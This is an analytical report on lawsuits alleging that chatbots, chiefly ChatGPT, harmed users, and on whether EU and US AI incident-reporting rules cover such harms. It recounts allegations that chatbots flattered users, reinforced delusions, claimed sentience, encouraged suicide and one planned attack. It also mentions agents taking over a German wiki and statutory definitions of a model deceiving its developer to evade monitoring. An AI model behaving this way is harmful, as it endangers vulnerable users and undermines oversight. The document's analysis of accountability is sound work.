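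According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a way they consider harmful, even though it had information about his age. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his mother says nobody warned her in that time.

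Her complaint is partly about an alert, but it also concerns the product. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in mid-February, so at least the last two months of these conversations must have taken place on newer models, which OpenAI had measured as much safer. If the family is right, the problem continued after both the update and the removal of GPT-4o, the model that made it famous.

The family also says that police found no other cause in his home life and identified the conversations as a contributing factor. Such a finding would be unusually strong evidence for one of these cases, but the account comes through the family and its lawyers. Parents don't always know how a teenager is feeling, and a police inquiry is not a clinical assessment.

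### The other private suits

Christian Madison's family alleges that GPT-4o became her confidante, her lover and finally her God, and told her she had to die to fulfil a prophecy. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* reported that the family calls the chatbot "excessively sycophantic" and that OpenAI disputes the allegations. ChatGPT allegedly sent Zane Shamblin, 23, an affectionate farewell after he indicated he was about to end his life, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website.

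Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in the same week as the Habibs, both survived. Tech Justice Law (2026), the group representing them, says ChatGPT manipulated each of them for months until they became psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

Joel Gavalas's suit against Google suggests the problem may not be confined to one company. He alleges that Gemini encouraged his son Jonathan to plan a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport and, when the plan failed, pressed him to take his own life. A regulator who collected reports only from OpenAI would miss any pattern across companies.

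### The suits by states

Florida sued first, in June 2026, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September it asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside supervision. The court had not ruled on that request by mid-November, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters.

The reported suit by eight states is actually eight separate suits. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) later confirmed in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints,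 so these suits, too, are closer to one set of allegations than to eight.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that this led it to reinforce delusions and coach users to harm themselves. They say OpenAI violated their consumer protection laws by deceptively presenting ChatGPT as safe. They also call its conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community's health or safety. They want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that those models share human values, which has little to do with the users in these cases.

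OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

A state's claim suits chronic harm better than a family's does, because an attorney general can sue over how a company treated the public without proving that the product killed a particular person. Of the lawsuits, the state cases therefore come closest to alleging a pattern.

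### Why the claims depend on what OpenAI knew

The private suits mostly combine three theories. One is design defect, which a plaintiff in California can prove by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design created risks that outweighed its benefits. Liability is strict, so in principle the company's knowledge doesn't matter. In practice it matters a good deal, because a jury weighing risks against benefits would want to know, for example, that OpenAI restored a milder but still sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 to avoid losing other improvements.

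A failure-to-warn claim depends more directly on knowledge. A company must warn about risks it knew of, or that experts could have discovered, when it sold the product. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was especially risky for people with mental illness but didn't tell them or, in the case of minors, their parents.

The negligence claims depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Tech Justice Law argues that Joshua Enneking's death was one of the "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale". In the four November suits over deaths, the lawyers also allege that ChatGPT broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That looks hard to prove, because someone must have acted deliberately and it is unclear whose state of mind would count when software wrote the words.

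Publishing a known limitation can help OpenAI's defence, because it is a kind of warning, but it can also help the plaintiffs, because it proves what the company knew. A notice in a system card is probably a poor warning, since few people in a crisis will have read one, but it is good proof of knowledge. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that it write less about its faults, and fear of lawsuits could likewise discourage voluntary reporting.

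### OpenAI's wider defences

The first obstacle for the product claims is whether product law applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the San Francisco proceeding, and that argument would decide the product claims if a court accepted it, according to The National Law Review's article. OpenAI made the same argument in Florida in October 2026, in suits over a university shooting, saying that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The negligence claims would survive such a ruling because service providers can also be negligent.

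*OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI told another court it should not have a psychotherapist's legal duty to warn the authorities about a dangerous patient. That case concerns violence against others, but if the argument succeeds, it could make it harder for families like the Habibs to claim that OpenAI should have alerted them.

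AI companies may also rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and on the First Amendment's protection of speech. Neither defense looks certain to work. Section 230 may not apply, because ChatGPT writes its own answers and the plaintiffs' claims target its design. As for the First Amendment, the judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

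People who suffered delusions but no physical injury may also find it harder to win product liability claims. In December 2025, according to Mondaq, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling app had caused addiction, because the state's law requires a physical injury for such claims. California's courts need not follow New York law, but if they took a similar view, much of the chronic harm that people attribute to chatbots would fall outside product liability law.

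### What the clinical evidence can show

The best evidence about an individual comes from doctors who have examined the patient and read the conversations. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the logs, the chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her doctors could show that the chatbot took part in the delusion, but they couldn't tell how she would have fared without it.

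Medical records cover more people in less detail. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 (about 7 in 10,000) whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, including worsened delusions. The true number is probably higher, since the search could only find cases where a patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. But the study can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill, because everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient. It also didn't compare chatbot users with similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

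In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led team (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They labelled the messages with 28 categories of behaviour. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Chatbot claims of sentience, and declarations of romantic interest by either side, were more common in longer conversations.

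This is good evidence that the behaviour in the complaints happens, and that it can persist over thousands of messages. It doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because the researchers chose people who already felt harmed. The link with conversation length is ambiguous, because long conversations may bring out worse behaviour in a model, or people who are becoming unwell may talk to it for longer.

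### What experiments add

Experiments can separate cause from effect because the researchers decide who gets a flattering answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, one of which had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

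So sycophancy can change what people believe about their own lives, and they tend to like the model that does it. The lawsuits allege a more severe form of the same mechanism. But these findings fall well short of showing that chatbots can cause psychosis or suicide. The participants had ordinary quarrels and talked to the chatbot briefly, and no ethics board would let researchers reinforce someone's delusion for three months to study the effects.

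Experiments in ordinary use would be more informative, and OpenAI may already have run one unintentionally when it A/B tested the April update. If it assigned users at random and kept their conversations, only the company could check whether signs of delusion or suicidal thinking were more common in the group given the more flattering model.

### Prior illness, heavy use and the size of the audience

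All of this evidence has two problems. People who are already ill may be more likely to develop delusions whether or not they use a chatbot, and people in crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis. Either would produce a link between ChatGPT use and harm even if ChatGPT had no effect.

ChatGPT also has so many users that some are certain to die by suicide shortly after discussing their feelings with it, even if it didn't contribute to their deaths. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would die by suicide each year. A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't, by their number alone, show that ChatGPT raises the risk.

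The same arithmetic also works against OpenAI. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, and nobody could identify them by studying cases one at a time, as lawsuits do. Detecting the effect would require comparing death rates between versions of the model or between similar groups of users.

Prior illness is a weaker objection in court than in science. Under California law, a defect generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, but not the only one. Michael Lines could win despite his bipolar disorder if he showed that ChatGPT made the episode substantially worse. The content of the conversations matters more to that argument than population statistics, because a chatbot that tells a manic user he is Christ has plainly failed him, whatever other problems he had.

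There is also evidence that chatbots help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared 106 adults given access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms had fallen after four weeks by an average of 51% in those with access and by much less in those on the waiting list. But clinicians helped build Therabot and staff monitored its messages, while ChatGPT's users have no such supervision.

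*Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that is closer to everyday use. Of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 3% said without prompting that the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students chose to use Replika and described their own experience, so this evidence of benefit is about as weak as the evidence of harm from people who say a chatbot hurt them. Nobody yet knows whether general-purpose chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

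The evidence is strong that these models have validated delusions and suicidal thoughts, and fairly strong that sycophantic answers can shift people's beliefs. It's plausible that such answers contributed to some of the deaths, and in cases like Lines's, the alleged conversations make that look likely. It isn't known how many people were harmed, or how many of them were mentally well before.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for incident reports

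A lawsuit brings together the conversations and what happened to the person afterwards. It can also force a company to hand over internal records and let lawyers question its staff under oath, whereas a company filling in an incident report chooses what to include. Lawsuits may also prompt voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations on the day the Raines sued, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the suit was the reason.

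Lawsuits are very slow to arrive. Christian Madison died on 9 June 2025, and her family sued in July 2026, about 13 months later. European law gives the company ten days to report a death when reporting is required.

| Person | Death | Suit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Suzanne Adams | Early August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | About 4 months |
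| Mathias Habib | 22 April 2026 | By 16 October 2026 | At most 177 days |
| Christian Madison | 9 June 2025 | July 2026 | About 13 months |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a reporting deadline usually starts when a company learns of the harm, and OpenAI may have first learned of some of these deaths from the lawsuits. Either way, anyone trying to protect other users faces the same delay. GPT-4o remained available for ten months after Adam Raine died. California generally gives families two years to bring a wrongful-death claim, so new suits over deaths in 2025 could be filed well into 2027.

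Lawsuits also cover an unrepresentative set of cases. A family has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered, and be willing to relive them in court, and its lawyers have to think the case can win. People who lived alone, deleted their chats, or recovered and would rather forget will rarely appear. Near misses hardly ever lead to a suit, though safety investigators in other fields value them because nobody has been hurt yet.

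Evidence uncovered in court proceedings may not reach the public either. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the San Francisco cases to need complex protective orders, which restrict who may see the documents the two sides exchange. A settlement can end the gathering of evidence altogether, as it did in Megan Garcia's case, which closed before a court had examined the evidence that Character.AI's design contributed to her son's death.

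Once lawyers serve OpenAI with a complaint, the company knows who died, when, and what the family believes ChatGPT did. It can then no longer cite ignorance as a reason for not reporting the death, and a rule that sets its deadline by when a company becomes aware of an incident would have a date to count from.

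## Did European Union law make these harms reportable?

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has required the developers of the most capable AI models to report deaths and serious harm to health in which their models played a part. The law makes no exception for faults the developer already knew about. But GPT-4o, the model in the best-known cases of 2025, was probably exempt until August 2027. The European Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. No public record shows that OpenAI or any other company has reported a user's death or psychosis to the EU.

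### Two reporting routes in the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system ..." one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

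A suicide and a severe psychotic episode both clearly belong on this list. Any argument that they were not reportable has to depend on the meaning of "incident", "malfunctioning" and "leads to". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and that companies had complained about trying to build reporting systems around them.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and some AI built into regulated products such as lifts. A chatbot for everyday use is normally not one of them. The Act also lists emotion recognition, but its definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so OpenAI's software for detecting signs of distress in typed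 messages doesn't qualify.

A chatbot sold as a medical device would be high-risk, but its provider would not have to report a death under Article 73. For medical devices, that article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Physical and mental harm falls under the medical device rules.

Article 73 was also not yet in force and was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to before then.

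*Article 55* matters much more for ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2025, its paragraph 1(c) has required providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4o or GPT-5, but both were flagship models, and the company has signed a code of practice written for providers of models in this category. It would therefore have difficulty arguing that it makes none.

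Article 3(49) defines incidents involving AI systems, but Article 55 binds the providers of models. GPT-4o is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around it that adds memory, a system prompt and filters. OpenAI makes both, so it can't easily use the difference to avoid reporting. But if another company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, OpenAI must report incidents, even though the other company may hold the conversations.

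### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how long "without undue delay" is, or what a report should contain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted for the Commission, supplied those details in July 2025. Its Commitment 9 covers serious incidents.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it complies. The Commission and the member states' representatives consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the Code's drafters warned that following it is not conclusive evidence. OpenAI is a full signatory, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon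 and Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta refused to sign.

Commitment 9 first requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other companies how to report incidents directly. A signatory therefore can't wait for a family to report a death that newspapers have already covered.

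A company must report a death within 10 days of becoming aware that its model was involved, and serious harm to a person's health "(mental and/or physical)" within 15 days. A psychotic episode can therefore count as serious harm without any physical injury.

The company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm, even if it has no proof. This standard is sensible because the cause of a suicide is so hard to establish that a rule requiring proof would produce almost no reports. But it also gives the company a lot of discretion. A company that sincerely believes its chatbot was not to blame can decide that it has no reasonable suspicion, and nobody outside would know that it had considered the question.

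The initial report covers the dates, the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, and what the company has done or recommends. Approximate dates are acceptable, so a harm that built up over months isn't excluded for lacking a clear start. Later reports must add a root-cause analysis, including what the user typed and what the model answered.

Incident reports must also include any patterns from the company's monitoring that are reasonably connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The drafters defined a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. This provision is the closest the EU's incident rules come to requiring reports on sycophancy itself. After one death, OpenAI would have to tell the AI Office what its monitoring had found about similar conversations. The most useful figure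 would be the number of bad answers, which OpenAI has not published.

Companies report near misses only as an attachment to a report on a serious incident. A company that had recorded thousands of near misses but knew of no death or serious harm would have nothing to report.

Commitment 9 also lets a company cover several similar incidents in the report on the first one if they all happen within the reporting deadline, though each death still counts as an incident. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved only once the company has taken corrective measures, including measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A company that kept shipping a model with a known limitation after it had led to a death could therefore have to send the AI Office about 13 updates a year. This would work much like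 periodic reporting, though a company might claim that a small change, such as a more prominent helpline notice, had resolved the incident.

The Code's ten-day deadline applies to "a death of a person", with no minimum number, and the drafters named public mental health as an example of what companies should consider when they list their risks. Both points count against an objection a company could raise, that the whole Code is about systemic risk and one person's death is not systemic. Samwald and colleagues did write, however, that every commitment should be read in light of the aim of managing systemic risks.

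Mental health is marginal in the Code. All signatories must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code uses "manipulation" to mean strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which doesn't describe a chatbot that agrees too readily with one user. A signatory could probably justify saying little about delusions in its risk assessments and still have to report a death.

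### How a disclosed fault could escape the Commission's draft guidance

In September 2025 the Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, its proposed interpretation of the reporting rules for high-risk systems. The draft expressly excludes general-purpose models. It still matters for ChatGPT because both reporting routes depend on Article 3(49), and the Commission would need a good reason to interpret the same words differently for different companies.

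The Commission defined serious harm to health broadly, including any condition that requires a stay in hospital and any psychological disease that impairs significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. The nine hospitalizations in The New York Times' count would meet that standard. Heavy emotional reliance on a chatbot probably would not, unless it developed into an illness. The Commission added in a footnote that the scale of the harm should generally count towards its seriousness, which might help mild harm to many people qualify.

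The Commission describes an "incident" more narrowly. The Act doesn't define the word, so the Commission looked for common elements in other EU laws and described an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance". It described a malfunction as a function not performing as intended, or a system falling short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. One of its examples is "Unexpected system behaviour".

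This wording could cause problems where a company has already disclosed a fault. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Suppose that its technical documentation said the same, and that a user then came to serious harm after a very long conversation in which the safeguards had weakened. A lawyer for the company could argue as follows:

1. The documentation said that the safeguards would be less reliable in a long conversation, and they were. The system therefore performed as documented.
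2. Such behaviour is typical of long conversations, so it was not a deviation.
3. The company had predicted the behaviour, so it was not unexpected.
4. There was therefore no incident or malfunction, and without one there can't be a serious incident, however grave the harm.

This argument is probably wrong, because a system can malfunction either by falling short of its documentation or by failing to perform as intended. OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to validate suicidal thoughts and had trained it to do the opposite, so this behavior was unintended even if the company admitted to it. If the argument were right, a company could reduce its reporting duties by documenting more of its faults.

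The Commission's examples also count against the argument. It listed misclassifications as incidents and described an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Every such system has an error rate, which its provider will normally have documented. If documented errors didn't count, many cases like this would not be reportable.

A reading based on harm avoids the difficulty. Under it, the test is whether the AI system's behaviour led to the death or injury, whatever the documentation predicted. This fits Article 3(49), which identifies a serious incident by its consequences. It also suits the Commission's aim of helping authorities to identify "potentially harmful patterns" early, since a pattern is behaviour that has already recurred. The Commission wanted to follow the OECD's approach wherever possible, and the OECD's definition of an AI incident doesn't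 require any deviation. The EU's definition for medical devices, which the Commission quoted in another footnote, includes undesirable side effects.

A company might have a better defence if it pointed to what the user did. The Commission would exclude incidents that result from users' "wrong, unexpected use", but not those that result from misuse a provider could reasonably foresee. OpenAI has already used this defence in the Raine case, so it would presumably try it with a regulator. But its own estimates suggest that a great many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide every week, so it would struggle to call such a conversation unforeseeable.

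The draft is also stricter than the Code about causation. It requires that the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Harm to someone who was already ill can still meet this test. If ChatGPT made Michael Lines's manic episode much worse, as he alleges, the harm would have taken a different form without ChatGPT.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission accepted comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not seem to have issued a final version, which became less urgent when the high-risk duties were postponed. Neither version could bind a court, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(49) means.

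The reporting form that came with the draft, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date the provider detected the incident and the date it became aware that the incident was reportable. These dates would usually be close together for a car crash, but they might be far apart for a chronic harm such as a delusion that developed over several months. A company could then be tempted to count its 15 days from the later date.

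### A worked example: one death, two models

Suppose a user in France dies by suicide on 10 September 2025, after five months of conversations in which ChatGPT validated the user's suicidal thoughts. On 1 October, the family's lawyer sends OpenAI the conversations. Does OpenAI have to report the death to the AI Office?

The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI's ChatGPT was on that market, and its search feature alone had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

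The user's location might matter. Article 73 requires providers to report an incident to the country where it occurred, which implies harm inside the EU. Article 55 contains no such limit. A death in California can reveal a danger to users in France who are talking to the same model, so there is good reason to want it reported. A company could reply that an EU safety law protects people in the EU. The Commission doesn't appear to have settled the point for chatbots. The best-known deaths, including those of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams, happened in the United States, so if the law covers only harm inside the EU, it would not have applied to any of them, whatever their dates.

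For the user in France, the answer depends mainly on the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This most naturally means that OpenAI did not have to report a death involving GPT-4o in October 2025. The Act arguably expects companies to take steps towards compliance before the deadline, but that expectation is hard to read as a duty to report a particular death.

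OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o probably didn't end the exemption. The Code treats versions tuned for different purposes as the same model, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a similar view of further training by the same provider. GPT-4o's whole time in ChatGPT, which ended in February 2026, therefore fell either before the duty began or within the transition period. OpenAI could have reported voluntarily throughout.

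OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, so the model had no transition period. OpenAI had to report the death if it reasonably suspected that GPT-5 had directly or indirectly led to it.

A real user would probably have talked to both models. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, so a user whose conversations ran from April to September would have used GPT-4o for about four months and GPT-5 for about one, unless they paid for a subscription and switched back. OpenAI would have to work out which model wrote each response. Even if the user's despair had deepened while they were using GPT-4o, GPT-5 would be involved if it had continued to validate that despair.

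If OpenAI followed the Code, and had not learned of the death earlier, the schedule would look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | The user dies |
| 1 October | OpenAI receives the conversations and learns of the death |
| 11 October | Initial report due |
| 8 November | First update due, if the incident is unresolved |
| Every four weeks afterwards | Further updates due |
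| Within 60 days of resolution | Final report due |

OpenAI's moderation software might have flagged the user's messages long before September. Those flags would show that OpenAI had evidence of danger, but not that it knew of a death. The lawyer's letter would show that OpenAI had evidence of danger and knew of the death.

OpenAI's prior knowledge would not excuse it from reporting, and might make a report harder to avoid. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. Five weeks later, it received a long conversation in which those safeguards apparently failed and after which someone died. OpenAI could hardly claim that a connection was too unlikely to suspect.

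A provider that failed to report in 2025 would have faced no immediate penalty, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether it could now fine a provider for a report missed in 2025. If the provider still hadn't filed it, the Commission might treat the failure as continuing.

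A company facing lawsuits in the United States would also have a reason to avoid filing. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubted whether this would hold in practice. A California judge doesn't have to follow that principle, and the family's lawyers would want to see a report saying that the company suspected its own model.

### Has anyone filed a report?

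Companies had no standard reporting form for the first three months of the duty. The Commission published one for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows the list in Commitment 9. The lack of a form would not have excused a company from reporting a death in October, but it may suggest that the AI Office did not expect many reports.

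The Commission has publicly confirmed one incident report from OpenAI, which concerned AI agents rather than mental-health harm. In September 2026 a spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged the report. OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had taken over a German wiki and used it as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Regnier would not say when the Commission had received the report.

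TNW observed that the agents had stolen nothing and that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it wasn't obvious which deadline applied, if any. OpenAI still filed a report on that episode, but there is no public sign of a report on any user's death, for which the Code sets a deadline of ten days.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, a Commission spokesperson also confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may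 not be.

By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. Public debate in Europe about incident reporting has therefore focused mostly on agents and computer security, and hardly at all on what chatbots tell people in distress.

There is little sign that the Commission has demanded reports on users' deaths either. Regnier confirmed on 1 September 2026 that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, but it isn't known whether any of them concerned mental health. The Commission has also answered questions about chatbots from Members of the European Parliament. Its answer in June 2025 concerned Meta's risk assessment for its chatbot, and one in early 2026 concerned ChatGPT's status under the Digital Services Act. Neither answer is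 known to have mentioned a death.

OpenAI may still have filed a report. The Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information, and the AI Office doesn't publish the reports it receives. The public knows about the wiki report only because journalists asked and Regnier chose to answer.

OpenAI still probably made no report about the deaths of 2025. GPT-4o was probably exempt, the best-known deaths happened outside the EU, there were no fines for failing to report, and a report might have helped the families suing the company. This is a guess based on OpenAI's incentives, not on evidence of what it did. Journalists could test it by asking the Commission whether any provider has ever reported a death, much as Euractiv asked about RubyGems.

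### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. These assessments don't have to begin with a death or any other event, so they suit chronic harm better than incident reporting does.

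These duties didn't apply to ChatGPT in 2025. By that October its search feature had far exceeded the user threshold, but the Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot could count as a search engine. It hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. It designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, five months after that target, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

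Meta's chatbot received attention earlier, probably because Meta had built it into services that the Commission had already designated. MLex's *Meta to submit AI chatbot risk assessment 'shortly,' EU's Virkkunen says* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, expected Meta to submit a risk assessment for it "shortly". EU law therefore treated a chatbot inside a social network as a possible systemic risk that summer, while the most widely used chatbot was subject only to the general duties of an online service.

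It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. But people who tell ChatGPT about their despair or delusions are usually not searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, noted that the search feature's 159.1 million EU users are only part of ChatGPT's total. They thought the chat function could still fall within the risk assessment as a "related system" of the search engine. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI could assess the risks of ChatGPT's search results and leave out the conversations that families have sued over.

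In a full risk assessment, OpenAI would have to consider whether ChatGPT harms users' mental health, but it would not have to report individual deaths to anyone or publish a count of harmful answers. Companies publish these assessments only after an audit, so OpenAI's first may not appear until 2028.

From January 2027, researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. In principle, they could compare users of different versions of a model, which only OpenAI can do today. They would need a regulator's approval and strong privacy protections, and OpenAI could object that a law on search engines gives researchers no right to data about private conversations.

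## Do frontier-AI safety laws outside the European Union cover them?

Frontier-AI safety laws outside the European Union almost certainly do not cover these cases. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", but all three use much the same definition, and neither a sycophantic update nor a user's suicide fits it. Under EU law, one death can be enough for a serious incident, while the American laws mostly also require a particular kind of event, such as the theft of model weights or a model escaping its developer's control. Elsewhere, a survey of twenty jurisdictions found no binding duty on model developers outside the EU.

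### What California's SB 53 makes reportable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law was therefore not yet in force during the cases of 2025, but it was when Mathias Habib died in April 2026.

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

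1. **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophic risk:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

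A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
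- evade the control of its developer or user

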